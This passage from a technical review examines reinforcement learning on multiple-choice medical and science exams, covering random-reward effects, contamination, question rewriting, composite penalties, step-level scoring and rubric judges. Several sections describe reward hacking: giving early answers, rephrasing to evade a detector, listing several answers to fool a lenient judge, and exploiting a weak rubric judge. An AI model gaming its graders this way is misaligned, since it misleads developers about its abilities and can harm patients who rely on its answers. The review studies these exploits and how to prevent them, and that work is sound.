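Rewarding answers by coin flip produced nearly three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, even though the coin flip carried no information about mathematics. OLMo2-7B improved significantly only with rewards for correct answers. Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse when rewarded at random or for wrong answers.

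Shao and colleagues trace much of Qwen's gain to a behavior it showed before this training. In 65% of its responses, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, though it could not run the code. Of those responses, 61% were correct, compared with 28% of the others. Training raised the share with code to about 90% or more, even when the rewards were random. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, but the same instruction lowered the scores of the OLMo and Llama models. When the researchers gave the format reward only to responses without Python, the gain from that reward disappeared. Under the same restriction, the MATH-500 gain from rewarding wrong answers largely remained, so the use of code explains only part of the effect.

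The wrong answers may also have taught the model something, since many were close to the right ones and the reasoning behind them could have been mostly sound. The result is consistent with Zhu and Kang's. In both studies, training on wrong answers produced lower scores than training on correct ones, but a model can lose several points this way and still finish far above where it started.

### Clipping and contamination

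A random reward has an average advantage of zero, so it should not favour any habit. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping limits updates unevenly and so strengthens what the model already tends to write. Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although scores in single runs could still rise or fall by chance.

Later work, reviewed in *Checking the Checkers*, disputes this explanation. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen had probably seen the test in its original training, which is called *contamination*, and random rewards may have helped it recall the answers. On a new, uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen and colleagues calculate that the clipping effect is too small to provide a useful signal.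 They also report gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, and attribute them to the strength of the original model. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the cause is still unsettled.

Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training cutoff, also suggest that contamination matters. Rewarding correct answers worked clearly better there than the other rewards, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

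### Control runs that isolate the key

A model may score higher after training on exam questions because it learned from the answer key, but also because it formats its answers better, reasons at greater length or has memorized the test. MedQA has been freely available online since 2020, so models may have already seen its questions. A careful study needs comparisons that rule out these other explanations one at a time.

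| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Untrained model with a better prompt | The model only needed to be told how to reason |
| Training with a reward for format alone | It learned the layout |
| Training with a random reward | Training strengthened habits it already had |
| Training with a scrambled key | It learned from practice at choosing letters |
| Test written after the model's training data ended | It remembered the test |
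| Several runs and a second model family | The result was luck or a quirk of one model |

*Checking the Checkers* recommends using format and random rewards as controls, along with newer tests and more than one model family. For exams, a scrambled key is a natural addition. The developer assigns each question a random letter from its options and keeps it fixed throughout training, so the model sees the same questions in the same format but the key carries no medical information. The difference in score between this run and one with the real key is a much better estimate of what the experts' answers taught than the total gain from training with the real key. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, which was only 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

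Testing different model families matters most because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. AlphaMed's gains are less open to doubt on this point because it was built on Llama. Its training run on automatically labelled PubMedQA questions also served as a partial control, and produced more than half the gain from the same number of MedQA questions.

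### Where the experts themselves are wrong

All these checks depend on someone knowing the right answer. In an audit, "correct" means that a second group of experts agrees, and those experts have often learned from the same textbooks as the first. In the early 1980s, most doctors attributed stomach ulcers to stress and excess acid. Doctors writing or auditing an exam then would have marked a bacterial cause as wrong. A model that had worked out the bacterial explanation from the evidence would have received a negative advantage for that answer.

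A vote among experts does not always settle a disputed answer. When HLE's organisers reviewed disputed questions, one reviewer sometimes knew of a decisive fact that the others had missed, such as a paper published decades earlier. Some of the questions come from contributors' own laboratory work, which outsiders can hardly check. A developer can remove the 689 questions that Zhai and colleagues left as uncertain, or reward one side of each dispute, but a single-letter key cannot mark an answer as uncertain.

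A rising training score can be a sign that a model is learning errors in the answer key. If a third of the keys in a subject are wrong, as in MMLU's virology questions, a model with perfect knowledge would match only about two thirds of them, and could score higher only by learning the errors. Medical knowledge beyond what experts already have must come from evidence such as experiments and patients' outcomes, and an answer key written before that evidence existed will penalise a model for using it.

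## Rewriting the questions or adding to the reward

A developer with expert exam questions can leave them out of training, rewrite them without options, or keep the options and make the reward depend on more than the chosen letter. Leaving them out wastes the experts' work. Rewriting them stops the model from earning reward by guessing the right letter, but a simple program can then no longer mark every answer, so a grading model must mark some of them, and it makes mistakes.

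### How two large developers handled the questions

In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Kimi Team reports that some hard problems have answers that are easy to guess, so a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning and still pass the check. The team therefore excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions from reinforcement learning. It also had a model guess the answers to its other general questions without writing any reasoning, and dropped any question the model got right within eight guesses.

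That screen would remove most exam questions even if the team had included them, because blind guessing among four options succeeds at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time. The screen would still remove some of them if the options were deleted first. A model that knows which antibiotic suits a pregnant patient can name it at once, and the screen can't distinguish that knowledge from a lucky guess. The method suits mathematics better than medicine, because answers in mathematics usually take some working, while many medical questions call for recall.

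ByteDance instead rewrote multiple-choice questions in fill-in-the-blank or short-answer form to rule out guessing. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), its report on the model that Guo and colleagues call Seed-Thinking-v1.5, describes starting with several hundred thousand competition-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The company removed unclear problems and those that an earlier model always solved. To catch wrong reference answers, human experts checked questions where strong models gave consistent answers that differed from the reference. About 100,000 problems remained.

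Both reports justify these decisions with arguments, not training comparisons. More than 80% of ByteDance's problems were mathematical, so most answers were probably numbers or expressions, which are the easiest to mark without options. The finished model scored 77.3% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test, and ByteDance attributes the gain largely to mathematical training rather than to more science questions. A model can apparently do well on an expert exam with little or no practice choosing options during reinforcement learning.

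DeepSeek, by contrast, kept its multiple-choice science questions that same year. The Kimi and ByteDance policies date from the first months of 2025 and may have changed since. Researchers have not settled on rewriting since then. Lu and colleagues created new multiple-choice questions for Golden Goose in 2026.

### Why deleting the options is not enough

Liu, Li and colleagues found that training only on multiple choice can make open-ended answers worse. They used a language model to check which questions still make sense without their answer options. Of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, 48.9% passed, as did 44.1% of 900 from MMMU. A question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" can't be answered without the statements.

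Even when a question makes sense without its options, removing them can make more than one answer correct. "Which treatment is best?" has one correct answer for the pregnant patient partly because the examiner listed nitrofurantoin and left out fosfomycin. Without the options, a model can reasonably answer fosfomycin, but it would be marked wrong because the key contains only nitrofurantoin.

### Four ways to rewrite a question

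Liu, Li and colleagues designed ReVeL ("Rewrite and Verify by LLM") to keep more of the questions while still letting a program mark most answers. It works in four steps.

1. A program picks out the questions with numerical answers.
2. A language model sorts the rest into questions with a short name or term as the answer, questions that need a sentence, and questions that depend on their options.
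3. A language model rewrites each question, following instructions for its type, and then refines the wording.
4. A program marks the numbers, the short terms and the option-dependent questions. An AI judge marks the sentences.

The table gives one of their examples for each type.

| Type | Original question | Rewritten question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Find the efficiency and power needs of a refrigeration system, with pairs of numbers as options | The same problem, with an instruction to give two numbers separated by a comma, the power in kilowatts | 4.87, 30.8 |
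| Keyword | Which company made the vehicle in the picture? Five options | The same question without options | BMW, Bayerische Motoren Werke or BMW AG |
| Open answer | "Goya created this work while", with four endings | What professional position did Goya hold when he created the work? | Court painter to the king of Spain |
| Option by option | Predict what a car will do next, with five descriptions as options | Judge each of the five descriptions true or false | True, False, False, False, False |

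Rewriting a question can give away part of the answer. The original options for the Goya question included political exile in England and studying antiquity in Rome. The new wording rules out both because it specifies a "professional position".

The option-by-option type has a larger weakness. If the original question had one right option, exactly one of the new statements is true. A model that learns this pattern can mark one statement true at random and be right one time in five, the same as before. It can also still eliminate options. The shares below show how much of each test this weakness affects. EMMA tests reasoning about scientific images, and MME-RealWorld uses detailed real-world photographs.

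| Test | Number | Keyword | Option by option | Open answer, AI judge | Marked by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 39.0% | 6.6% | 50.3% | 4.1% | 95.9% |
| MMMU | 31.3% | 33.5% | 18.2% | 17.0% | 83.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.7% | 19.6% | 19.9% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| MME-RealWorld | 3.3% | 55.7% | 12.6% | 28.4% | 71.6% |

EMMA has the highest share of questions that a program can mark, but the options for half of its questions are stored under another name. Without those questions, a program can mark between 46% and 65% of each test.

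ReVeL marked 98.5% of 600 sampled responses correctly, compared with 97.3% for an AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, working alone. Its main advantage was accepting fewer wrong answers, 0.3% compared with the judge's 2.0%. On MMMU, the judge did slightly better because ReVeL rejected more right answers. The responses came from models that had not trained against either grader, so the figures do not measure how accurate the marking would be once a model can earn reward by fooling it.

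### What training on rewritten questions changed

Liu, Li and colleagues then trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on rewritten versions of the 5,000 ViRL questions from their earlier experiment. The table shows averages over the four tests. The "ordinary open-ended questions" were already in ViRL.

| Training questions | 3B, with options | 3B, open-ended | 7B, with options | 7B, open-ended |
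|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 21.3% | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| Multiple choice and ordinary open-ended questions | 41.8% | 21.8% | 47.8% | 29.5% |
| Rewritten questions | 40.7% | 28.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |
| Rewritten and ordinary open-ended questions | 40.9% | 27.2% | 46.5% | 33.0% |

The abstract of the 2026 conference version, by Liu, Li and colleagues, gives the open-ended gain as about six percentage points. This is the average of the gains over the untrained models, 6.7 points for the smaller model and 5.5 for the larger. Compared with training on a mixture of original multiple-choice and open-ended questions, rewriting raised open-ended scores by 6.2 and 4.5 points but lowered scores on the tests with options by about one point. Training on a second set of 15,000 rewritten questions produced similar open-ended averages, 29.0% and 32.4%.

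The open-ended tests were rewritten by the same procedure as the training questions, so the models had practised their formats. On EMMA, where half of the questions require a list of true-or-false verdicts, the smaller model's score rose from 5.7% to 18.6%, by far its largest gain. Part of that gain could come from learning to mark exactly one statement true. Without EMMA, the average gain over the untrained model is 4.6 points for the smaller model and 5.0 for the larger, so format practice on that test does not explain most of the result. Testing the trained models on questions with the options deleted would be a cleaner test.

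### Converting medical exams

Medical answers are harder to convert because one disease or drug can have several names. In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) started with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of MedQA and MedMCQA. They removed questions that were short, that three small models all answered correctly, that asked for the incorrect option, or that had more than one right answer. GPT-4o looked for other questions whose answer might not be unique, then rewrote the remaining ones as open-ended problems with a reference answer.

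About 40,000 questions remained, or one in five. Many of the others were dropped for being easy, and a developer could keep those. The check for a unique answer matters more, since it should remove questions like the one about the pregnant patient, where a second drug is also acceptable. Chen, Cai and colleagues still kept 4,000 questions in their original form in the training data to help the model generalise.

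They marked the answers by *answer matching*, in which a language model receives the free-text answer and the reference and judges whether the two agree. This is easier than judging a medical answer from scratch, because the model mainly has to recognise equivalent answers, for example that "Macrobid" is a brand name for nitrofurantoin. They hand-checked 200 judgments from the two stages of their training.

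| Marking method | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o compares the answer with the reference | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| A program searches the response for the reference text | 70.5% | 74.5% |

An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on 20,000 examples was right more than 90% of the time, so a developer does not need a leading commercial model to judge every rollout.

The researchers first had GPT-4o search for reasoning that led to the right answer, then finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 of the resulting solutions. Next, they used PPO on the remaining converted problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 for a response that didn't reason before answering. PPO raised the average over five medical tests from 63.0% to 66.6%. Finetuning the original Llama on the multiple-choice questions and their answers barely changed its average, from 58.4%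 to 58.2%.

Chen, Cai and colleagues conclude that simple multiple-choice training is ineffective, but their comparison changed more than the question format. The multiple-choice model learned only to give the answer, while the other also learned from GPT-4o's reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning. AlphaMed later started from the same Llama model and did better by applying reinforcement learning to the original multiple-choice questions. Converting the questions is therefore unnecessary for a high score on medical exams. The comparison should have tested whether conversion produces better answers to a doctor's open question, but all five tests had fixed answers.

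### A grader that can be wrong

An AI judge that is right 94.5% of the time can be nearly as reliable as a program that reads every letter correctly, because the answer keys the program relies on contain errors. If the judge made mistakes at the same rate on right and wrong answers, its $J$, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, would be 0.89, close to the 0.91 of a four-option exam with 6.5% wrong keys. The greater danger is that a model can learn which kinds of wrong answer the judge accepts and produce more of them.

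A judge with high average accuracy can also be unreliable on difficult cases. ByteDance's first judge agreed with the reference labels on more than 98% of training examples, but it was right on only 82.7% of 456 difficult cases that people had labelled. For example, it only sometimes accepted 524,288 as equal to 2¹⁹. ByteDance then trained a second judge to write out its reasoning before deciding, which got 99.3% of the difficult cases right. The comparison favours the second judge, because ByteDance had picked cases that the first one could not handle reliably. ByteDance also reports that the second judge makes it harder for a model to exploit loopholes, but takes considerable computing.

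A model could exploit answer matching by listing several answers. If it replies "nitrofurantoin, fosfomycin or cefalexin" and one of these is the reference answer, a lenient judge will accept the response, and a text search certainly will. The strict program for reading letters rejects a response with two letters. Instructing the judge to reject responses with more than one final answer would prevent the same exploit in free text, as long as the judge applies the rule consistently.

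### Penalties for early answers and broken format

Instead of changing the questions, a developer can keep the options and add terms to the reward. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, addressed two habits that Zhang, Liu and colleagues had seen in Med-RLVR, giving the answer before any reasoning and putting the reasoning outside the required tags. Their reward is

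$$R = R_{\text{key}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{early}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{key}}$ is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The formula gives no value for a right answer in the wrong format. $P_{\text{early}}$ is based on how closely the text between the thinking tags resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is". A small language model converts the text and each phrase into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the penalty equals the highest similarity between the text and any phrase, if that similarity exceeds a threshold. $P_{\text{format}}$ is a fixed penalty for too many words before the thinking tag. These terms require no labels beyond the original answer key.

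If a developer used such a reward with GRPO, the penalties would matter most when the answer key gives no signal. Suppose all eight rollouts choose nitrofurantoin, and two of them give the answer early with a similarity of 0.8. Those two get a reward of 0.6 and the others get 1, so the advantages are −1.73 and +0.58. The whole update then depends on the similarity measure, which is useful if the measure is accurate. But one of the listed phrases is "We can conclude the answer is", which could also end a careful argument.

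Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 MedQA questions and tested them on 200 questions from each of two sets. Each cell below shows accuracy, then the share of responses that broke the rules, both as percentages.

| Model and test | Untrained | Trained without penalties | Trained with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MedQA | 41 / 3 | 41 / 11 | 42 / 6 |
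| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU-Pro health | 18 / 30 | 20 / 32 | 15 / 36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MedQA | 10 / 60 | 34 / 23 | 40 / 5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro health | 12 / 57 | 19 / 45 | 19 / 20 |

Qwen broke the rules much less often with the penalties. Llama broke them less often on MedQA but more often on the other test, where it also lost accuracy. With 200 questions per test, accuracy differences of a few points could be chance. The researchers also measured violations with the same detector that set the penalty, so a model that had learned to phrase an early answer differently would appear to have improved. Zhang, Liu and colleagues saw this rephrasing when they penalised early answers.

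Bin Tarek and Beheshti report that fifteen people compared 150 pairs of responses and chose the penalised model's response more than five times as often as the untrained Llama's. Because the other model was untrained, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalties. The published chi-square value of 13.4 is also too small for this result, since a five-to-one split among 150 judgments would give at least 27.

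None of these penalties depends on whether the reasoning is true, so a false argument for the right drug would still earn the full reward if it appeared in the correct tags.

### Scoring each step

Rewarding individual steps can address such errors, but someone has to define a good step. In *Breaking Failure Cascades*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) did this for open-ended questions about medical images. They took reference reasoning from an existing dataset and had GPT-5-mini check every sentence of a model's response. A sentence counted as valid if it agreed with the reference reasoning or helped to reach the right answer.

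Their method, called MRPO, changes GRPO's advantages when the final answer is wrong. If a response has $K$ steps and an advantage of $A$, every token in an invalid step $k$ gets

$$-\,e^{\,1-\frac{k-1}{K-1}}\,|A|$$

while tokens in valid steps get $+|A|$. In a five-step response with $|A| = 1$, an invalid first step gets −2.72 and an invalid last step gets −1. The researchers penalise early mistakes more heavily because they had found that an early mistake often leads to further ones.

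This corrects one fault of ordinary GRPO, because sound steps in a rollout that ends with the wrong drug now get a positive advantage. It does less about false reasoning that ends in the right answer. Invalid steps lower the whole response's reward, but MRPO does not single them out. On a multiple-choice exam, these responses most need correction, because weak reasoning often reaches the right letter.

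Jung and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on about 13,000 examples. With MRPO, average accuracy over eight tests was 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than with GRPO. The share of responses whose first invalid step came early fell from 58.6% before training to 21.6% with GRPO and 13.4% with MRPO, so GRPO accounted for most of the improvement. The same judge used the same criteria for both the training signal and this measurement. The criteria also have a loophole. A sentence counts as helpful if it mentions the right answer, so on an exam question about drugs, a model could name all the listed options in every sentence.

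Labels for whole responses are easier to collect than labels for steps. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge called Med-TIV using only labels for whether the reasoning as a whole was correct. The judge searches medical documents as it reads, and earns reward when its verdict matches the label. When Med-TIV weighed up to 32 sampled answers to each question, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 23.5% on MedQA and 32.0% on MedXpertQA, both relative to the model alone. Part of that gain may come from combining many answers, which often helps even without a judge. The answering model stayed fixed, so the experiment does not show whether Med-TIV would remain reliable if a model were trained to satisfy it.

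### Rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one question, each with a weight. For the pregnant patient, it might give 5 points for recommending nitrofurantoin, 3 for explaining why ciprofloxacin is unsuitable and 2 for advising a urine culture. An AI judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. A response that names the drug and advises the culture, but does not mention ciprofloxacin, earns 0.7. Doctors can write the criteria, but language models often do because every question needs its own list.

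Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how models exploit such a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, or GPT-OSS-120B, a much stronger one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and calculated how many the whole panel rejected:

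$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, training increasingly rewarded responses that did not meet the criteria. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the score of the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end. Exploitation of the weak judge grew in the same way in medical runs with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

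Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrongly accepted criteria into three groups of similar size. In the first, a judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, such as one that named nitrofurantoin without the required warning about late pregnancy. In the second, the judge credited a claim that the response only implied. In the third, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific point. Both judges made these three kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes overall.

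Even accurate judging did not guarantee better answers. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. This is probably because about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded a response for containing something and only about 9% concerned errors or unwanted content, so a model could score higher by saying more, even when some of it was wrong. The overall verdicts came from AI models rather than doctors, and each setting had only one training run, but the drop in factual correctness is a serious concern for medical use.

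They also found a way to tell when to stop training without using the panel. The model writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less probability the same model assigns to those responses without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The weak judge's scores were still at or near their highest at the end of training, when the panel's had already fallen.

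An answer key checks much less of a response than a rubric does, but a program can apply it exactly. A developer can limit the rubric's influence by giving its points only to responses that match the key. A fluent response that names the wrong drug would then earn nothing, although a false argument for the right drug could still earn rubric points for completeness.

### Reasoning before the options appear

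Another possibility is to show the options only after the model has reasoned from the stem and stated an answer. The model would then immediately choose a letter. Marking stays simple, and the written reasoning cannot consist of crossing out options.

Raman et al. and Piercy et al. used versions of this procedure only to test finished models, so its effect in training is still speculative. It would not prevent blind guessing, and it needs questions that make sense without their options. A developer would also have to stop most reasoning models from reasoning again once the options appear.

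### Matching the remedy to the problem

A developer can handle different questions on the same exam differently. A physics problem with a numerical answer loses little without its options. A diagnosis with a single accepted name can become an open-ended question with a list of synonyms. A question about which of five statements is true needs its options, so improving the distractors makes more sense. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, Iterative Distractor Curation beat three ways of removing the options on average, but mostly on multiple-choice tests, so the result matters most to a developer preparing a model for another exam.

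| Failure | Remedy | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guesses | Rewrite questions with numerical or short answers | A language model to rewrite them and an AI judge for some answers | Moderate: open-ended gains in two sizes of one model, on tests rewritten the same way |
| Elimination of weak distractors | Iterative Distractor Curation | About 90 minutes on eight processors for 10,000 questions | Moderate: 1.7 and 2.5 points over ordinary training, mostly on multiple-choice tests |
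| Preference for one letter | Shuffle the options | Almost none | Strong: no letter keeps an advantage, though clues in the wording remain |
| Poor answers without options | Mix open-ended questions into the training | Suitable questions and a way to mark them | Moderate: several models of 3 to 9 billion parameters |
| Early answers and broken format | Composite reward | Almost none | Weak: mixed results on small tests |
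| False reasoning behind a right letter | Check each step or each cited claim | Reference reasoning or sources, and many calls to a judge | Moderate for cited claims, weak for steps on exam questions |
| Reward ignores the rest of the response | Rubric | Criteria for every question and a strong judge | Mixed: higher rubric scores, but less accurate and longer answers |
| Guessing instead of abstaining | Reward abstention or accurate confidence | Little computing, but a risk that the model stops answering | Moderate for confidence, weak for abstention on exams |
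| Wrong answer key | Have specialists recheck suspicious questions | Often more than 30 minutes of expert time per question | Fairly strong: a correction based on error rates failed when wrong keys matched the model's own mistakes |
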